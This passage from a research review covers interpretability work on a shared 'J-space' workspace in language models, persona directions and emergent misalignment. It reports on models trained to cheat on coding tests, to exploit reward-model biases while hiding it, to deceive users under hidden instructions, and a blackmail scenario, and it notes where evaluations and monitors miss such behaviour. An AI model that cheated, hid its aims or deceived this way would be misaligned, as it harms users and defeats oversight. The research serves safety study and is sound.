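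Swaps must also work in the model for each task separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 meets this condition, but Qwen 3.6 27B apparently does not. The outcome could well be mixed. If "eight" changed the rhyme but each group of heads served only its own task, the model would have two connected systems.

### Modules, entry and recurrence

In its summary for general readers, Anthropic calls the J-space a "privileged mental workspace" and compares Claude's internal organisation to that of human minds. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules with specific functions.

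The lack of identified modules affects what "broadcast" can mean. In the traditional theory, even a computation that doesn't use the workspace's contents takes place inside a module that receives them. Claude's line wrapping doesn't use the count in the J-space, and nobody has shown that it is part of a larger module that receives anything from there. The image encoder in an image-reading model is a more obvious module, but in the models that Huang and Wang describe, it processes the image before the language layers run, so it cannot receive a broadcast from them.

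How information enters the J-space is also unexplained. One way to study this would be to ask questions that require different kinds of information, such as a line's length or the next word's part of speech, and compare the components that bring that information into the J-space. If the same components bring in whatever each question requires, the J-space has a shared entry mechanism, whereas different components for each question would mean that information enters by independent routes. A further test would change one concept in the J-space while keeping the text the same, and check whether this changes which concepts enter next, as the theory requires.

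Recurrence is harder to find because a single pass through a transformer has none of the brain's feedback loops. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a key difference but suggest two partial substitutes. Successive layers could stand in for successive moments, and a model receives the words it writes as new input.

*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), which appeared before the J-space research, judged several models against six requirements from their architecture alone. It treated the whole residual stream as the possible workspace. It rated base models as partial on shared availability and selection, weak on limited capacity, and absent on contents that persist and change in a controlled way beyond a single episode. The persistence rating rose to partial for ChatGPT when the paper counted its memory feature, which lies outside the network. The J-space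 is a better candidate than the whole stream for limited capacity, but it does not improve the rating for persistence.

Dehaene and Naccache still see a close functional parallel with the human workspace. They find it especially interesting that the J-space emerged through training, even though the model's original design doesn't separate a workspace from modules. They expect the brain's workspace to rely on dedicated neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space uses the same neurons as the model's other processing. They consider that difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine can perform the same function. Their commentary developed through exchanges with Anthropic while the paper was still changing, so it is not fully independent, but they proposed some of the tests before anyone knew the results.

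The two hemispheres of a split-brain patient are disconnected and can disagree. Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether a suitably divided model could host two J-spaces that disagree in the same way. Such a model would be a useful control for the experiment with sums and rhymes. If the experiment failed to detect two streams in the divided model, it could not be trusted to rule them out in Claude.

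## Whether preferences and character carry over between contexts

The swaps and ablations so far targeted facts, plans and calculations, each of which matters to a few tasks. A disposition such as honesty, or an aversion to harmful requests, should affect nearly everything a model does. Developers train such dispositions mostly as traits of one persona, the Assistant. A base model learns to predict text by all kinds of authors, and post-training then teaches it to write as the Assistant. Post-training could shape one representation of the character that the model uses in every context, or it could shape the model's behaviour separately in conversation, programming and fiction.

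### The Assistant's reactions in the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a post-trained Claude model with its base model. Both have a J-space, but its contents differ while the model reads a user's message. In one prompt, a user who has taken Tylenol reports that "all my pain is gone". The J-lens lists the words a model is poised to say. At the word "is", the post-trained model's list included "safe" when the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, and "unsafe" and "WARNING" when it was a dangerous 8,000 mg. The base model's list contained words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

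Nine other prompts mentioned a bereavement in passing. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" reached the top of the readout in both models during the reply, but the post-trained model represented them more strongly during the user's message as well. Part of the difference is therefore timing. A post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's next word, as a base model does, so it can use the positions in the user's message to prepare its answer.

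The post-trained model retains traces of the Assistant when it plays another character. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the post-trained model just before the reply began. They did not rank highly when it spoke as Claude, and they never did so in the base model. The post-trained model apparently represents its upcoming reply as a departure from its default character, although the researchers did not test whether this representation restrains what the character says.

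Another experiment shows that the model can represent a preference without acting on it. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of a reply that picked the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout immediately afterwards, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. When the supplied text instead contained a factual error or misstated another person's preference, the same kind of internal conflict arose, but the model defended the mistake only 3% of the time.

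### Directions that many characters share

In 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues used stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to derive directions for 171 emotions in the model. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the Assistant. The model must therefore represent whose emotion it is in some other way.

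Personas also share a set of directions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The most important direction ran from theatrical and fantastical roles, such as the bard, to roles such as the consultant and the reviewer. The default Assistant was close to the consultant's end.

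The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average for the other roles. Pushing activations away from the Assistant made the models more willing to take on another identity. Qwen 3 32B, for example, invented a birthplace and a career. Much of the axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. When the researchers added the direction to base models and had them complete "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant.

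A model's position on the axis depends on the conversation. It stayed near the Assistant's end when simulated users wanted help with code or writing, and drifted away when they discussed their emotional problems or the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous turn. The drift may therefore be mostly a response to each new message rather than a change of character that builds up over time.

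To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum τ for the activation's component along the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length one, the new activation is

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0).

With τ = 5, a component of 3 rises to 5 and a component of 7 stays the same. Applying this minimum in several later layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful responses to prompts that impose a malicious persona by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. One direction therefore affects conduct across many personas. It does not capture the whole character, because the angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

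### Preferences under different personas

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether personas share a representation of their preferences. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and calculated a utility for each task from the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations at the end of the task description. They call the probe's direction the preference vector. On new tasks, the Gemma probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87.

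The researchers trained this probe on the Assistant alone and then applied it while Gemma played other personas. The hardest case was an evil persona whose preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. The probe's predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's choices, whereas a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences would tend to show a slightly negative correlation.

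Interventions had a much larger effect. The researchers added the preference vector at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. Over the range of strengths they used, the chance that a persona chose a given task went from about 5% to 95%, averaged over six personas. The intervention could make the evil persona choose a helpful task, so the vector does not simply increase obedience to the persona prompt. During open-ended conversation, the same vector made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was. These results are consistent with the personas sharing a representation of how desirable something is to the current persona, while differing in what they find desirable.

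Personas only partly share their representations of preferences. When the researchers applied probes trained on one non-Assistant persona to another, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and only 0.43 with the second's. Much of what a probe detects therefore seems to stay the same when the persona changes. The predictions also showed no particular tendency to match the Assistant's preferences, which counts against the idea that every character is the Assistant playing a role.

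Results are mixed for personas created by training instead of a prompt. The probe carried over to all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into Llama 3.1 8B. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 122B to be a sadist, probes hardly transferred between the sadist persona and the Assistant, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. A probe trained on the sadist itself reached 0.71, so the model did encode the sadist's preferences in some form. Steering with the preference vector also did not have a comparable effect in Qwen. The researchers suggest that larger models may keep their personas' preferences more separate. Qwen 3.5 122B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which could make intervening in a single layer less effective.

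### How narrow training spreads

If contexts share a representation of character, training that changes it in one context should affect others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write code with security flaws also led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects from health to car maintenance. They compared GPT-4o's sparse autoencoder features before and after training and found one that was more active in every misaligned model. In ordinary text it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting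 it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Training on bad advice about cars can strengthen a malicious character, because that makes the advice more likely, and the character then gives bad advice on other subjects too.

The same generality makes the change easy to reverse. Training on 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment of the insecure-code model to 0.1%, and training on a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open models, where the harmful training also suppressed features for the Assistant's identity.

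Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets develop similar representations of misaligned behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* adds that a model can also learn only the narrow behaviour it is trained on, which has its own linear representation. To achieve this, the researchers had to add a KL divergence penalty, which discourages changes in the model's output probabilities. Without the penalty, models tended to learn the general solution, which was more stable and efficient. Training therefore tends to produce a disposition that carries over between contexts, although a network can also learn one that does not.

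Such training does not always produce one coherent character. Wang and colleagues saw different patterns of misbehaviour after different datasets, none of which matched the effects of any single feature. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, although they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on between 65% and 97% of test questions.

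In a preliminary analysis, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the one for self-assessment in all the models. This would allow a model to change its behaviour without changing how it describes itself, but it can't alone explain why only some of the models described themselves accurately.

Other researchers doubt that a persona is the right explanation. *An Emergent Mirage (2026)* found that a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This is a good reason to distrust claims about how permanent the change is, but it has less bearing on the steering experiments, which altered the models' behaviour without further training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical (2026)* instead explains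 the spread by how the base model represents the training data. That need not conflict with the persona account, because the base model may represent two pieces of bad advice similarly precisely because the same sort of character would give both.

### When a behaviour stays local

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, investigated why some trained behaviours spread and others don't. They trained two small models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under one of 15 system prompts. They defined a behaviour's narrowness as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A behaviour that occurs 90% of the time under the training prompt and 30% elsewhere has a narrowness of 60 points.

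Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activation from its default. The further a prompt moved it, the narrower the behaviour learned under that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The researchers suggest that a default persona influences all the others. On this account, training spreads when it changes the default persona and stays local when it changes only a more distant character.

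They also tested this explanation by using unrelated web text to train the model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, before teaching it the new behaviours under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Matching the playful prompt to some other character also made the later behaviours spread more, though usually not as much as matching it to the default. This had moved the prompt closer to the default too, so the results are compatible with the explanation but do not separate it from others.

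Two deliberately misaligned models show a similar contrast in the J-space. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues made the first by training a model on documents about cheating in programming tasks, then rewarding it on coding problems where it could cheat. Samuel Marks and colleagues made the second treat the systems that score its answers as biased in certain ways, such as toward chocolate in recipes. It learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

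| | Coding cheat | Bias exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the J-lens readout | "fake", "secretly", "trick" | "reward", "bias" |
| Where they appear | Ordinary coding requests | All three kinds of prompt tested, including "What is 17 times 23?" |
| Where they do not appear | Prompts unrelated to coding | The same prompts in a model without the hidden aim |

The first model's disposition seems to depend on the subject, while the second carries its aim into unrelated tasks, where the words appear next to "assistant" and "bot". The comparison is not controlled, because the models were trained differently and the researchers looked for different words. The words are also weaker evidence of intent than they seem, because in the coding model they were already common after it was trained on the documents, before any reward for cheating. At that stage, they could reflect a plan to cheat or only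 an association between programming and cheating.

### Training a reflection the model never writes

If the same representations support both what a model would say and how it acts, teaching it what to say should change its actions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted 10,000 partly completed tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote answers with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out Claude's values. The researchers then trained the model to produce these answers without the principles. The training did not directly reward any change in how the model carried out the tasks.

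The researchers tested the model without interrupting it. In the first test, an agent that had failed to find a software bug had created a fake one, and the model had to write a progress report. In the second, the model played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive the user, such as a medical consultant who must promote traditional remedies. Graders scored the answers from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for open deception. The researchers then repeated both tests after removing the J-lens directions that training had made more active for words about ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth".

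| | Fake bug | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Training improved the score for the fake bug by 0.18. With the directions removed from both models, the difference was only 0.03, so nearly all of the improvement depended on those directions. The result was weaker in the second test, where removing the directions also made the original model more deceptive. The trained model still scored 0.25 better than the original, compared with 0.33 before the removal, so on that comparison about three quarters of the improvement came from something else.

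Still, practice in describing good conduct did change the model's conduct. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a method of addition that it doesn't use, and nothing suggests that a better description would change how it adds. Honesty in these tests seems more closely connected than addition to what the model can say about it. Training on thousands of conscientious paragraphs may instead have made the Assistant more conscientious in general, as training on bad advice makes it more malicious. Training a second model on the same reflections, attached to unrelated tasks, would help distinguish a general shift in character from principles tied to particular situations.

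### Inconsistent behaviour from a single mechanism

A model that behaves well in one context and badly in another does not necessarily have two mechanisms. Suppose it refuses a request whenever

harm − fictionality > 1,

where both quantities are strengths of representations that every context shares. In a conversation, a request with a harm of 3 and a fictionality of 0 gives 3, and the model refuses. In a role-play, the same request might have a fictionality of 2.5, which gives 0.5, and the model complies. Its behaviour is inconsistent, but its processing is fully integrated. Another model could have one refusal circuit for conversations and another for role-play, and behave in exactly the same way.

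Setting the representation of fictionality to zero during the role-play could distinguish the two models. The first would refuse, but the second would be unaffected if its role-play circuit did not use that representation. The blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was similar. Removing words such as "fictional" from the J-space changed the model's behavior in some runs, although the scenario stayed the same. At least some of the difference between its behavior in tests and in real situations could therefore come from one mechanism with different inputs.

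The same approach would clarify which part of the coding cheat is limited to programming. Researchers could add the model's representations of "secretly" and "trick" while it answers an ordinary question. If the model then deceived the user, it could use the same disposition outside programming, and only the trigger would be specific to code. If it did not, the deceptive behaviour itself would more likely belong to a separate mechanism, provided that adding the same representations did cause deception on coding prompts.

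Evaluators can't assume that a test result will carry over to a new context just because the model uses the same mechanism there. The inputs to that mechanism also have to be similar. After safety training, the model that cheated on coding tasks behaved well in chat-like evaluations but remained misaligned when it worked as a programming agent. Testing a model only on technical questions, which keep it close to the Assistant persona, would miss the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in emotional conversations. A monitor trained on the Assistant can fail for a similar reason if another persona uses the same direction differently.

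In some cases, the transfer is regular enough to predict. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. They converted each rate p to a value z on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Across models and training settings, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a line,

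z(new subject) = α + β · z(training subject).

Sycophancy rates were about the same on new subjects as on the training subject. Unsafe behaviour spread less, and its rate was harder to predict in a model the researchers had not used to fit the line.

The slope β also depended on which layers they trained. When unsafe medical advice spread to questions about home repairs, β was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. If α were −1 in both cases, two models that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 36% and 26% of the time, so evaluators who tested only medical advice would miss the difference.
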